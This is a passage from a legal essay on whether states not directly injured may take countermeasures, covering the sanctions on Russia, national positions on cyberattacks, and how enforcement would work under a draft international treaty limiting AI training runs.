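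Tams and Dawidowicz infer from states' use of sanctions that states believe sanctions are lawful, and Brunk uses similar reasoning to infer the opposite belief from states' restraint. Both inferences require other explanations to be unlikely. The ICJ's predecessor applied this requirement strictly in the *Lotus* case (1927), holding that abstention counts toward a customary rule only if states are conscious of a duty to abstain.

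Governments had many other reasons to hold back. Belgium feared having to bear the losses if Russia won a claim against Euroclear. Russia could retaliate against European companies, and in May 2024 its courts ordered the seizure of assets of Deutsche Bank (€239 million), Commerzbank (€93.7 million) and UniCredit (€462.7 million). Other holders of reserves might have moved their money out of the euro. China, Saudi Arabia and Indonesia reportedly worried about the precedent. Governments may also have wanted to keep the reserves as a bargaining chip for peace negotiations.

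Legal doubts certainly contributed to the EU's restraint. Lawyers advised the European Commission that confiscation would be unlawful, but apparently mainly under domestic law, which would be enough to explain the restraint. The EU also received a legal opinion that favoured third-party countermeasures and called the contrary view "rigid". EU leaders assumed that there might be a lawful way to use the assets, since they reserved the right to do so in accordance with international law.

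Even if Brunk is right that governments thought confiscation unlawful, their reason is unclear. They may have believed that non-injured states cannot take countermeasures at all. But they may equally have believed that such states can take reversible countermeasures, which would be consistent with being willing to freeze the reserves but reluctant to confiscate them. Their restraint is therefore reasonable evidence against a right to confiscate, but weak evidence against third-party countermeasures in general.

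### The EU's airspace ban

Days after the invasion, the EU also closed its airspace to Russian aircraft but left it open to other countries' aircraft. The closure has attracted much less attention than the freeze, but the obligation it broke is easier to identify. Russia and all the EU's members are parties to the Chicago Convention of 1944, the basic treaty on civil aviation. Article 9 lets a state close its airspace for reasons such as public safety or an emergency, but the state may not single out one country's aircraft.

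The ban conflicts with the convention most directly where it stopped non-scheduled flights, such as charter and private ones, to which Article 5 gives a right of passage. The convention gives scheduled airlines no general right to enter foreign airspace. They need special permission, usually under a bilateral air services agreement. For scheduled flights, the question is whether EU members had agreements with Russia that allowed them to suspend its landing rights at once. The same question arose over Yugoslavia in 1998.

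The EU's members may also have a defence under Article 89, which preserves the freedom of action of states affected by a war, "whether as belligerents or as neutrals", and of states that declare a national emergency and notify the International Civil Aviation Organization. They could argue that the war in Ukraine affected them as neutrals. This might justify closing airspace near the fighting, but it less obviously justifies keeping Russian aircraft out of Portugal. If neither article applies, they can excuse the ban only as a third-party countermeasure, because Russia did not attack them.

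Russia imposed counter-sanctions and complained to the International Civil Aviation Organization that the aviation restrictions violated the Chicago Convention. The complaint gives EU members an unusually direct reason to state their legal position, but by 2025 they had not publicly invoked third-party countermeasures. They may also disagree about whether such measures are lawful. The ICJ held in the dispute over Qatar that a countermeasures defence does not prevent the organisation from hearing a case, and the losing side could appeal to the ICJ. If EU members raised the defence there, the Court would find it hard to avoid deciding whether non-injured states may take countermeasures, unless it found that the restrictions had not violated the convention.

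## Government statements on cyberattacks

The governments that froze Russia's reserves gave little legal explanation for doing so. In the same years, however, many governments published detailed papers on how international law applies to cyber operations, and some stated directly whether a non-injured state may take countermeasures.

### Why cyberattacks drew out legal opinions

From 27 April to 18 May 2007, attackers flooded the websites of Estonia's government, banks and media with traffic to make them unreachable. Estonia accused Russia. As a NATO member, Estonia could have asked its allies for help against an armed attack. But in *States' Discourse on Third-Party and Collective Countermeasures in Cyberspace*, Delerue doubts that this attack was grave enough to count as one.

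In 2022, a similar attack on Costa Rica used ransomware, which encrypts a victim's data until someone pays. It paralysed the country's tax and customs systems and kept health workers from their patients' records. Dias (2024) recounts in *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace*, a Chatham House study, that the government refused to pay the $25 million demanded by two criminal groups based in Russia. It asked Microsoft, the United States, Israel and Spain for technical help. If a state was responsible, Costa Rica could have taken countermeasures, such as disabling the servers behind the attack. But a government that needs foreign experts to restore its own systems may lack the expertise to do this.

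A state that suffers an armed attack can call on its allies to use force in collective self-defence. If the attack is less serious, the victim has a right to take countermeasures but may lack the skill to do so, and it is unclear whether a more capable ally may act in its place. The ally also needs a legal excuse more than a government that imposes sanctions does, because disabling computers in another country may well violate that country's sovereignty. Many sanctions are retorsion, which is unfriendly but lawful.

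Harold Koh, the US State Department's legal adviser, gave the first detailed national statement on cyber operations in September 2012. In December 2018 the UN General Assembly asked for the national views of the states taking part in a new expert group on cybersecurity. Fifteen of the group's 25 states published theirs in July 2021, seven of them for the first time. In such a paper, a government can claim a right to take countermeasures without admitting that it has broken an obligation, because it is not defending any particular act. Governments have good reason to avoid that admission when they impose sanctions.

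### General interest, request and assistance

Governments use the phrase "collective countermeasures" for at least two different things, and sometimes confuse both with ordinary assistance:

- An ally acts in the general interest if it responds to the breach of an obligation owed to all states, or to a group of states that includes the ally. This is the third-party countermeasure that Article 54 left open.
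- An ally acts on request if it takes a countermeasure because the injured state asked it to. The attacker need not have broken any obligation toward the ally.
- An ally gives assistance if the injured state takes the countermeasure itself and the ally supplies intelligence, software, training or money.

A right to act on request would go further than the ILC's 2000 draft, which would have let states act on an injured state's behalf only if they had their own legal interest in the obligation. The first two categories can overlap. Ukraine, for example, has asked other states to respond to a breach that concerns all of them.

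### What governments have said

Estonia opened the debate on 29 May 2019, when President Kersti Kaljulaid told a NATO cyber conference that "states which are not directly injured may apply countermeasures" to support the victim. Delerue reads the speech as a call to change the law, because Kaljulaid said that Estonia was "furthering" this position. In 2021 Estonia went further and said that states can take countermeasures individually or collectively, as with self-defence.

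New Zealand also moved toward accepting collective countermeasures. In December 2020 it was "open to the proposition" that victim states could ask other states for help in applying countermeasures. In the 17 June 2025 version of *The Application of International Law to State Activity in Cyberspace*, it took the position that victims "in limited circumstances, are able to request assistance" of this kind. Both times, the government reasoned that all states have an interest in compliance with international law and that the attacker may be much stronger than the victim.

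Other governments base their position on the kind of obligation the attacker broke. In December 2022 Poland said that "the evolution of customary international law over the last two decades" supports countermeasures in the general interest, particularly against breaches of peremptory norms such as the ban on aggression. In April 2024 Austria accepted countermeasures against a state that breaches an obligation *erga omnes*, "especially if" the victim has asked for help, so a request strengthens the case but is not essential. In February 2025 Colombia also accepted countermeasures over such breaches, without mentioning requests from the victim.

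Costa Rica took the broadest position in July 2023, a year after the ransomware attacks. Its position allows other states to respond to breaches of obligations *erga omnes* "or upon request by the injured State". Ireland said in the same month that practice since 2001 indicates that "third party or collective countermeasures" are permissible in limited circumstances. It referred first to violations of peremptory norms and then to states that lack the technology to respond alone. Delerue counts Ireland as accepting both kinds of countermeasure, but admits that the Irish government may have mixed them up.

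France rejected the Estonian view in September 2019. It said that collective countermeasures "are not authorised" and that it therefore could not take countermeasures when another state's rights were infringed. This wording best fits countermeasures taken at the injured state's request, but France has since rejected collective countermeasures without distinguishing between types. Canada was more tentative in April 2022, when it said that it did not, "to date, see sufficient State practice or opinio juris" for collective cyber countermeasures.

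Britain and Denmark have not taken a firm position on collective countermeasures. In May 2022 the British attorney general said that states could consider how the law "accommodates, or could accommodate" a victim's call for a collective response. Denmark wrote in July 2023 that the question did not seem fully settled. It thought there might be cases in which the victim of a breach of an obligation owed to all states could ask others to take countermeasures. It is unclear whether Denmark means that both such a breach and a request from the victim are required, or that either is enough.

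| State | Date | In the general interest | At the injured state's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 2019, 2021 | Not addressed | Accepted in 2021 |
| France | 2019 | Apparently rejected | Rejected |
| New Zealand | 2020, 2025 | Not addressed | Accepted in 2025 |
| Canada | 2022 | Unclear | Rejected for now |
| United Kingdom | 2022 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Poland | 2022 | Accepted | Not addressed |
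| Denmark | 2023 | Open to it | Unclear |
| Ireland | 2023 | Accepted | Probably accepted |
| Costa Rica | 2023 | Accepted | Accepted |
| Austria | 2024 | Accepted | Not addressed separately |
| Colombia | 2025 | Accepted | Not addressed |

In June 2025 Delerue counted 33 states with published positions on cyber operations, of which only these eleven addressed countermeasures by non-injured states. With New Zealand's update included, seven of the eleven accept such countermeasures in some form, two reject them and two leave the matter open. Of the seven, five accept countermeasures in the general interest, and three or four accept them on request, depending on how one reads Ireland's statement. The Netherlands would be a sixth supporter of general-interest countermeasures, but it took that position in 2024 outside its cyber paper.

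Thailand and South Korea also published positions in July 2025. Thailand (2025) discussed countermeasures only by the injured state and called them a last resort. South Korea's statement, its first, was cautious. In *National Position of the Republic of Korea*, Shin (2025) mentions South Korea's views on attribution and due diligence but none on countermeasures by non-injured states. The Council of Europe counts 35 states and two international organisations that have published positions.

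Neither the African Union nor the EU took a stance on collective countermeasures. The African Union's common position of January 2024 does not mention countermeasures, and the EU's declaration of November 2024 does not address those by non-injured states. EU members would have had difficulty agreeing on a text, since Austria, Estonia, Ireland and Poland accept some form of these countermeasures and France rejects them.

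### An attack on a hospital network

Suppose a state's intelligence service encrypts the records of a foreign hospital network. The hospitals cancel operations, but nobody dies. The victim state can prove who did it. The attack is still running from a server in the attacker's territory, which an ally can reach but the victim cannot.

In *Scenario 17*, a teaching case in the Cyber Law Toolkit, the victim asks its allies to publicly blame the attacker and impose travel bans on the hackers, among other things. The ally would normally need no legal excuse to do either, but it would need one to disable the server if that violated the attacker's sovereignty.

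If the ally disables the server and claims to act in the general interest, that justification will probably fail. The attacker has wronged the victim in particular, by violating its sovereignty or intervening in its affairs, and has not obviously broken an obligation owed to all states. Austria itself observes that cyber activities "would rarely breach such an obligation". Poland and Colombia could therefore accept general-interest countermeasures and still consider the ally's action unlawful. They might judge it differently if the attack on the hospitals were part of a war of aggression, and on Austria's view the ally would then not need a request from the victim.

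If the ally relies on the victim's request, Estonia, New Zealand and Costa Rica could accept its defence, while France and Canada would reject it. The ally would have to observe the limits that bind the victim, including proportionality to the harm done to the hospitals. It would also bear the risk that the victim had accused the wrong state.

The ally could instead give the victim the server's location and the software to disable it. The victim would be an injured state taking its own countermeasure. Under Article 16 of the ILC Articles, a state that knowingly helps another commit a wrongful act can share responsibility for it, but a lawful countermeasure is not a wrongful act. The ally could be responsible only if the assistance itself broke an obligation the ally owed the attacker, or if the ally knew that the victim's response would not meet the conditions for a countermeasure, for instance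 because the attack was over and the victim wanted revenge. Canada expressly allows assistance, as long as the injured state alone decides how to respond.

Whether an operation is legal may thus depend on which government carries it out, and this would also matter for the sabotage of an AI project. But an ally could lend its cyber unit to the victim, and the operation would then count as the victim's own, because Article 6 of the ILC Articles attributes the acts of a borrowed state organ to the state that borrowed it. For this to apply, the victim would have to be in charge of the unit, which is hard for a government that sought help because it lacked expertise. Delerue notes that governments have hardly discussed such lending.

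Some changes to the facts would alter the result for everyone. If the server were in an uninvolved country, neither the victim nor the ally could use the attacker's breach to excuse an intrusion there. If patients had died, the attack might have counted as an armed attack, and the ally could have relied on collective self-defence. Under New Zealand's view of sovereignty, a state may take "necessary measures, with minimally destructive effects" to defend against malicious cyber activity. If that covers an ally briefly disabling one server, the ally does not need an excuse.

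### Which claim has the better legal basis?

Schmitt and Watts argue in *Collective Cyber Countermeasures?* (2021) that states may lawfully take countermeasures on behalf of an injured state, although they concede that the law is unsettled. Schmitt took the opposite view in 2014, and attributes the change to new threats and to discussions with officials in many countries. Schmitt and Watts think that weak states have no usable remedy against powerful ones if only the injured state may respond. They add that states already enforce the law together through the Security Council and collective self-defence, and that the ILC identified no prohibition on collective countermeasures.

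The lack of a prohibition is weak evidence that collective countermeasures are lawful, because an ally whose intrusion violates sovereignty needs a rule that excuses it. The UN Charter contains such a rule for collective self-defence but not for collective countermeasures, and Canada expressly distinguishes the two. Supporters also warn that without collective countermeasures, victims may exaggerate cyberattacks, calling them armed attacks, to get help. This concern is serious, but it is about what the law should be.

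Scholars also disagree about which kind of collective countermeasure has the stronger legal basis. Schack, in *Collective Countermeasures Upon Request*, considers a right to act at an injured state's request narrower and better founded than a right to respond when a government abuses its own citizens. Dias, by contrast, finds growing but still insufficient support for general-interest countermeasures, and holds that international law does not let outside states take countermeasures merely because the victim wants them to. The objection to acting on request is that an injured state's right excuses only its own conduct toward the violator. If it could let other states use that right, the violator would face countermeasures from states it had never wronged.

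The 1986 *Nicaragua* judgment supports Dias on this point, since the ICJ reserved countermeasures to the alleged victims. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 study of the law on cyber operations, reports that most of its experts relied on the judgment to call countermeasures on behalf of another state unlawful. But Crawford thought the Court might have decided differently if the victims had asked the United States for help. The embargo on Argentina, which Britain had requested, also fits Schack's view better than Dias's. The few states that have taken a position are almost evenly split between the two claims, so government statements do not settle the disagreement.

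### How much the statements prove

The statements provide evidence of *opinio juris* that was missing from most of the embargoes and asset freezes. According to the ILC, an express public statement that customary law permits a practice is the clearest indication of *opinio juris*. Poland has said that it considers general-interest countermeasures lawful, so nobody has to infer this view from its conduct.

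But seven governments are a small part of the UN's 193 members, and none of them is African or Asian. China, Cuba, Iran, Kazakhstan, Kenya and Pakistan published positions that do not mention countermeasures, and Brazil has questioned whether the ILC's rules on them merely codified existing custom. It would be wrong to count the other governments' silence as consent, because a government's general opinion seldom calls for a response from others when it does not concern an actual operation.

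The statements also differ in scope and weight. New Zealand's reasoning concerns compliance "in cyberspace", which makes it weak evidence about a flight ban or an asset freeze. Poland, Ireland and Austria rely on general customary law, so their views also apply to sanctions. Denmark calls its paper its official position, while Switzerland describes its own as "neither exhaustive nor conclusive". Shin points out that a government may not act on the view it states in such a paper.

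Very little public state practice accompanies these opinions. The United States has acknowledged offensive cyber operations against Russia in support of Ukraine, but according to Delerue, no state has publicly justified a cyber operation as a countermeasure. States may have carried out such operations secretly, but secret conduct is poor evidence of custom because other governments cannot accept or protest what they do not know about.

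Supporters could combine the legal opinions from the cyber debate with the practice of imposing sanctions. Ireland and Poland seem to do this when they refer to developments since 2001, although neither names the measures it has in mind. Both also take part in the EU's sanctions on Russia, so their conduct may match their legal views. The EU's diplomatic service concluded in a research paper that those sanctions are lawful general-interest countermeasures. An Italian regional court has also called them "real countermeasures", although Italy is not among Delerue's eleven states.

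This makes the case for general-interest countermeasures stronger than it was in 2001, at least for grave breaches such as aggression. It adds little support for countermeasures taken at an injured state's request. An ally that disabled a server used in an ordinary cyberattack on a hospital would still have to rely on a handful of national opinions and would have no public precedent.

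## If a party broke an AI treaty

States have no practice of enforcing limits on AI development, because no treaty in force contains such limits. The Council of Europe (2026) describes its framework convention on AI as the first binding international treaty of its kind. The convention is meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it does not restrict how powerful a system may be. It has also not entered into force, which requires five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members. In late October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States and the United Kingdom. Only the EU, which is not a Council of Europe member, had ratified.

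For now, the law of countermeasures can be applied only to a draft, because other talks have produced less. At their Washington summit on 25 September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to continue a dialogue on AI and discuss a way of notifying each other of incidents, as Mills (2026) reported in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*. In November, a UN conference in Geneva gave itself until 2028 to "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons, without committing to binding rules, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

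### The draft agreement

The fullest draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at every cognitive task. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published it in November 2025 as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They concede that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

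The draft limits the arithmetic used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations. Parties may not carry out or permit a training run of more than 10^24 operations unless the agreement's technical body grants an exception. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs are unrestricted. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times the permitted maximum.

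Small operators could hardly break the ban by accident. Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, take around a week to perform 10^22 operations. At that rate, the chips would take about two years to reach 10^24. Parties must keep any larger cluster in a declared facility that inspectors can visit, so a serious violation would require a hidden data centre or the misuse of a declared one.

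Under Article XI, any party may raise a concern about another's compliance. The other party must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that does not resolve the matter, the complaining party can turn to the Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China. The Council can order an inspection, and the host must give access within 24 hours. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring or the surrender of hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions".

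However, the Council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block the inspection and the finding if it stood accused. Article XII avoids this veto by letting each party act alone. If there is "credible evidence" that any state is developing superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or is about to, a party may take necessary and proportionate Protective Actions. These include sabotaging the project by cyberattack, seizing chips and bombing data centres. They are a last resort, and except in emergencies the party must first try other means, such as trade sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. It must publicly state its target and the conditions for stopping. The Executive Council reviews the action, but the United States and China could presumably block criticism of their own actions.

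### Who is injured by a training run?

Suppose one party secretly trains a model with 10^25 operations, ten times the limit, and inspectors prove it. If another party wants to respond by suspending obligations it owes the violator, its legal position depends first on whether it is an injured state.

The run has not yet hurt anyone, so few parties could claim to be specially affected. The violator's closest competitor might be an exception. If China broke the limit, for example, the United States could argue that it had given up its own lead in return for China's restraint.

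The other parties' best argument is that the training limit is an interdependent obligation, which is how Oshita (2026), in *Dynamics of Reciprocity in Disarmament Law*, classifies the NPT's ban on developing nuclear weapons. The AI limit would work the same way if each government gave up large training runs because the others did. The draft offers support for this. Its preamble ties the agreement's stability to verifying that all parties comply, and Scher and colleagues warn that if one country left to race for superintelligence, others might follow. If this is right, every party may take ordinary countermeasures without relying on Article 54 of the ILC Articles.

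But Scher and colleagues' reason for the ban suggests a different answer. They believe that superintelligence could kill everyone, including the people of the state that built it, and they call the incentive to cheat illusory. A government that shared this belief would have as much reason to refrain from building it after a rival had cheated as before. Its obligation would then resemble the duty not to torture, which does not depend on whether other states comply. Oshita describes a similar disagreement over nuclear weapons. Some supporters of the treaty that prohibits them altogether seem to regard disarmament as an obligation *erga omnes*, comparable to the ban on genocide, and to deny that it is interdependent.

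The interdependence argument is probably the stronger one for the leading AI powers. Governments would join such a treaty for mixed reasons, and a rival's more capable model could threaten their military or economic position long before it threatened humanity. The argument is less convincing for a small state that has no large data centres and could not have used the freedom it gave up. The small state's position matters because the third form of injury in Article 42 requires the breach to radically change the position of *all* the other parties. The small state could reply that it accepted inspections and controls on its chips only because everyone else did.

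The size of the breach also matters, because minor lapses do not injure every party. A run of 1.1 × 10^24 operations, or a late update to the register of chips, would hardly change any party's position radically. Article II of the draft requires parties to assume that unauthorised development above the limits aims at superintelligence. This would make a bad motive easier to prove, but Article 42 concerns the effect of the breach. *The ‘Injured State’ in Case of Breach of a Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Happold, 2012) asks which states can react to which breaches, and the same question would need to be answered for each kind of breach of an AI treaty. Labelling the whole treaty "interdependent" would not be enough, especially since that category is hard to define, as the title of Urs's *The elusiveness of 'interdependent obligations'* (2024) suggests.

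The violator may also be a company. Under the draft, a party must not permit any entity in its jurisdiction to exceed the limit, so a government that let a company do so would be in breach. If the government discovered the training run, reported it and stopped it, as the draft requires, other states would have little reason left to take countermeasures. They could still demand reparation, which might mean deleting the model. Deletion is hard to verify because even one hidden copy would defeat it.

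If the limit is not interdependent, it is still an obligation *erga omnes partes*, because it protects a collective interest of the parties. Any party could demand that the violator stop, but its right to take countermeasures would be at least as uncertain as in the earlier cases. It would possibly be more so, because governments such as Austria and Poland have accepted third-party countermeasures mainly for breaches of obligations owed to all states. Parties that were not injured could still assist an injured party's countermeasures (Chatham House, 2024).

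### What the drafters could write

States can settle most of this in the treaty itself. Article 55 of the ILC Articles gives such special rules priority over the general rules on countermeasures, which the commentary in *Countermeasures* calls "residual". One sentence in the treaty could provide that a party that exceeds the training limit injures every other party, and that each of them may take countermeasures. The parties would then not need to agree on whether the obligation is interdependent or whether customary law allows third-party countermeasures.

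The draft contains no such sentence. Article XI does not specify whether its procedure replaces countermeasures, but it probably doesn't, because most of the remedies are optional. *Countermeasures to Ensure Compliance with Nuclear Non-Proliferation Obligations* likewise treats countermeasures as an option open to parties to the NPT, although the IAEA and the Security Council have their own procedures. A party to the AI agreement that took countermeasures would still have to answer its opponent's questions under Article XI, since countermeasures do not release a state from dispute settlement. But it would not have to wait for the Executive Council before acting, because the Council is a political body, not a court.

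The drawback of calling the obligation interdependent is that, under the law of treaties, a material breach would also let every other party suspend the treaty toward everyone. Governments could then lawfully resume the training that the agreement was meant to stop, and one violation could restart the race. The drafters can prevent this by stating that no breach entitles another party to exceed the limit. The ILC's commentary confirms that a treaty can protect an obligation from countermeasures in this way. The best clause would therefore treat every party as injured but let the parties suspend only other obligations, such as those under trade or aviation treaties.

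The treaty should also specify which violations are serious enough to trigger the right to take countermeasures. A hidden computing cluster or a refused inspection could qualify, while late paperwork would lead only to questions. The accused state should have no vote on whether it broke the agreement. If the United States and China reject this rule, an independent panel could at least publish findings of fact. A clause on the combined effect of many states' countermeasures would fill a gap left by the International Law Commission.

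### Five responses to one violation

Assume that the treaty contains none of these improvements and that the violator refuses to stop. Another party considers five responses:

| Response | Legal class | Proportionate? | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop chip exports | Retorsion, or a trade restriction that a security exception may cover | Very likely | Yes |
| Suspend an air services treaty | Countermeasure | Probably | Yes |
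| Freeze central bank reserves | Countermeasure if immunity binds governments, otherwise probably retorsion | Depends on the sum and the breach | Yes, by releasing them |
| Disable the training cluster remotely | Countermeasure if it falls short of force | Probably, if it affects only the unlawful run | Only if the cluster can restart |
| Bomb the cluster | Barred as a countermeasure | Irrelevant | No |

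Each response classified as a countermeasure is lawful only if the party is injured or if non-injured states may take countermeasures.

**Chip exports.** No state has a general duty to sell chips to another, and the draft treaty doesn't guarantee any party a supply. Every transfer of AI chips between parties already needs the technical body's approval, so the body could stop deliveries without anyone breaching the draft treaty. But stopping them could still conflict with trade law, because GATT restricts export bans between WTO members.

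GATT's security exception, Article XXI, lets a member take action that it "considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The action must concern nuclear materials, arms or goods that supply a military establishment, or be taken in time of war or another "emergency in international relations". In 2019 a WTO panel reviewing Russia's restrictions on Ukrainian goods in transit held that panels can check whether an emergency exists, but that a state acting in good faith largely judges for itself what is necessary. Russia won because its relations with Ukraine had deteriorated into an emergency.

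A secret training run that the parties regard as a threat to their survival could well create such an emergency, particularly if the military ran the project, but a university slightly exceeding a limit would not. In 2022 another panel held that the tension over Hong Kong was not grave enough to justify American labelling rules for Hong Kong goods. The link between the threat and the measure also matters, and it is obvious for a ban on AI chips but much less so for one on clothing or wine.

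The enforcing state could not easily rely on GATT's other exceptions. Mexico tried this when it taxed soft drinks to make the United States comply with the North American Free Trade Agreement. It invoked Article XX(d), which allows measures necessary "to secure compliance with laws or regulations". According to *Countermeasures*, the European Communities objected that Mexico's reading would let states use the exception to take countermeasures without meeting any of the usual conditions. The WTO panel held in 2005 that the exception covers enforcing domestic law, not pressing another state to observe a treaty, and the appeal judges agreed. The European Communities also said that whether countermeasures can excuse a breach of WTO rules at all was a difficult question. A state that stops chip exports would therefore do better to invoke the security exception.

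**Flights.** If a party suspends landing rights without the required notice, as the EU's members did in 1998, it has to justify the suspension as a countermeasure. A flight ban is unrelated to AI, so its proportionality is harder to judge. The party could instead end the aviation treaty lawfully by giving notice, but a year's delay would make this useless against a training run that takes months.

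It is unsettled whether immunity protects a state's reserves from being frozen. A single freeze may also breach several agreements at once. In that case, according to the commentary, the measure must be proportionate as a whole.

But it is hard to say what would be proportionate to a risk. A freeze of $100 billion looks excessive if the run did no harm, but almost no peaceful measure is excessive if even a small chance of human extinction counts as the injury. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance that AI will cause extinction at around 10%. That figure covers all future advances in AI, and a single run ten times above the limit accounts for only a small and unknown part of it. A tribunal would probably avoid the calculation and ask how far the run undermined the treaty, much as the *Air Service Agreement* arbitrators weighed the principle at stake. On that approach,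 a temporary freeze of some reserves seems defensible after a large and deliberate violation, but not after a small one.

Remote sabotage of the cluster is the response most closely aimed at the breach, since it stops the forbidden activity and little else. It probably violates the other state's sovereignty and so needs a legal excuse. If the operation only interrupts the computation, the owner can resume work later, and an injured state could defend it as a countermeasure. Burning out the chips is irreversible, and many lawyers would treat it as a use of force because it has the same effect as a small bomb. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli operation that Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent, destroyed Iranian centrifuges. Permanently erasing the model lies between these cases. It causes no physical damage but cannot easily be undone, although one could argue that the violator had no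 right to keep the model.

The cluster may also run software for hospitals or belong to a company from a third country. A countermeasure does not excuse harm to the rights of other states, so the attacker would have to know what else is running on the machines.

Article 50 rules out bombing as a countermeasure, however limited the strike, so the state would need authorisation from the Security Council or a valid claim of self-defence. Article XII of the draft is an attempt to supply another legal basis.

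### What the parties can authorise in advance

A state that has validly consented to an act cannot complain that the act wrongs it. Parties to an AI treaty can therefore agree beforehand that a violator will lose landing rights or access to its reserves. Because the violator consented to these measures, they would not need to be justified as countermeasures. The agreement works only between the parties, because they cannot waive other states' rights.

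The parties could also consent to sabotage. Scher and colleagues mention that American and Chinese officials could install kill switches in each other's chip clusters, though their draft does not include this. A party that used such a switch under the agreed conditions would be applying the treaty, but one that broke into the cluster from outside would have to prove that it was injured.

The draft also goes further than general law because countermeasures require an actual breach, while Article XII requires only "credible evidence". A party that sabotaged a data centre that complied with the treaty, acting on good but mistaken intelligence, might therefore have broken no obligation to the owner's government. States are free to agree to this for measures short of force. It would encourage quick action, but it would also shift the burden of intelligence errors to the accused.

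The parties also promise not to regard "measured" Protective Actions as provocative or respond to them with "reprisals or sanctions". This promise is valid as a waiver of countermeasures against peaceful measures, and it even waives retorsion. *Article XII*, a version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses "shall not", the usual wording for a treaty obligation. It also requires the Executive Council to report on each action to a conference of all the parties.

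The promise covers only actions that comply with Article XII, so it is least reliable when a government denies the violation, which is also when it is most needed. That government will say that the evidence was not credible or that the attack was excessive, and that it is therefore free to retaliate. Only the Executive Council could settle the dispute, and it needs the agreement of both the United States and China.

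The promise also does not appear to cover trade sanctions and asset restrictions, because the draft treats them as steps that come before Protective Actions. Nor does the draft authorise parties to break other treaties to impose such sanctions. A party that was not injured could therefore face lawful retaliation for freezing the violator's reserves, while a party that sabotaged the data centre could invoke the promise. This gives governments a reason to skip the milder measures that are meant to come first under Article XII.

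Article XII, which authorises force, is legally the weakest part of the draft. Article 103 of the UN Charter gives Charter obligations priority over the agreement, and the ban on aggression is also a peremptory norm. Under the law of treaties, if a treaty conflicts with such a norm when states conclude it, the whole treaty is void, not just the conflicting article. In theory, Article XII could therefore invalidate the training limit too. A court would probably avoid this by reading the article as permitting only force that the Charter already allows. The draft could state this limit explicitly. Article X already requires surveillance to be consistent with international law, but the draft has no such requirement for military action.

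Scher and colleagues rely on self-defence, which they say may require pre-emptive action because of the speed and scale of the threat. Article 51 of the Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and some governments extend it to imminent attacks. Training a model is neither an actual nor an imminent armed attack. The draft is based on the danger that a machine escapes its makers' control, so the state that trains it may not intend to attack anyone. The draft's precedents, such as the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the strikes on Iran in June 2025, show that governments sometimes bomb weapons programmes, but not that other states accept this as lawful. When Israel destroyed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the Charter.

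Consent is a better argument than self-defence. A government may invite foreign troops to fight on its territory, and the African Union's founding treaty gives the Union a right to intervene in member states over genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. Parties to an AI treaty could perhaps accept intervention in advance too, but lawyers disagree about whether such consent still counts when the government in power objects. Intervention by the African Union also requires a decision by its assembly of member states, and the UN Charter requires regional organisations to obtain the Security Council's authorisation for enforcement action. The draft would let one state bomb another on its own assessment of the evidence. Consent given years earlier is unlikely to make that lawful, and the target could still claim its right of self-defence.

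### Who would bear the cost?

Even a well-drafted right to take countermeasures only permits parties to act, and the draft does not oblige any party to use it. The Executive Council "can" call for sanctions, a party "may" take Protective Actions, and Article X encourages but does not oblige parties to look for dangerous projects in non-party countries.

Sanctions create a free-rider problem. If they bring the violator back into compliance, every party benefits, but only those that imposed them pay. Suppose ten parties would each gain $20 billion from restored compliance, and each party's sanctions cost it $1 billion and raise the chance of success by three percentage points. A party that acts alone expects to gain $600 million, less than it spends, so it does nothing. If all ten acted, the chance would rise by thirty points and each would expect to gain $6 billion, or $5 billion after the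 cost of its sanctions. But a party that left the sanctions to the other nine would expect to gain $5.4 billion and spend nothing.

Legal doubt further discourages states from imposing sanctions. If there is a 10% chance that a tribunal will find the sanctions unlawful and award the target $2 billion, the expected cost to the enforcing state rises by $200 million, not counting any countermeasures by the target. A government looking for a reason to stay out can also cite the uncertainty, as Britain did at first over the Yugoslav flight ban. A treaty clause that treats every party as injured would remove much of this expected cost, but the enforcing state would still lose exports.

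Free riding is less of a problem when one party has a lot at stake. A state that valued compliance at $1 trillion would expect to gain $30 billion from the same sanctions and would impose them alone. If the United States and China both feared superintelligence as much as Scher and colleagues do, each would police the other without being obliged to. Free riding is more likely after modest violations, or when most governments doubt the danger. It is also likely when the violator is a great power, because smaller parties then have the most to lose. The Netherlands, for example, could put real pressure on a violator by stopping exports of the most advanced chip-printing machines, which only ASML, a Dutch company, makes. But ASML would lose the sales and the government would face the retaliation.

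Any duty to impose sanctions would have to come from the treaty itself. The ILC Articles require states to cooperate to end serious breaches of peremptory norms, but a limit on AI training is not a peremptory norm, and the ILC acknowledged that even this duty to cooperate may go beyond existing law. A treaty duty would make it a breach to leave sanctions to other parties, and it would spread the costs. It would also give each government a clear legal answer if the violator objected, because the violator had accepted the duty when it joined.

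The League of Nations required its members to cut all trade and financial relations with any member that went to war in violation of its Covenant, but the members later agreed that each would decide for itself whether a violation had occurred. When Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, most members imposed sanctions, but they left out oil. Austria, Hungary and Albania refused to take part. The League lifted the sanctions in 1936, after Italy had conquered Ethiopia. This duty probably led more states to take part than permission alone would have, but nobody was willing to enforce it against members that did too little.

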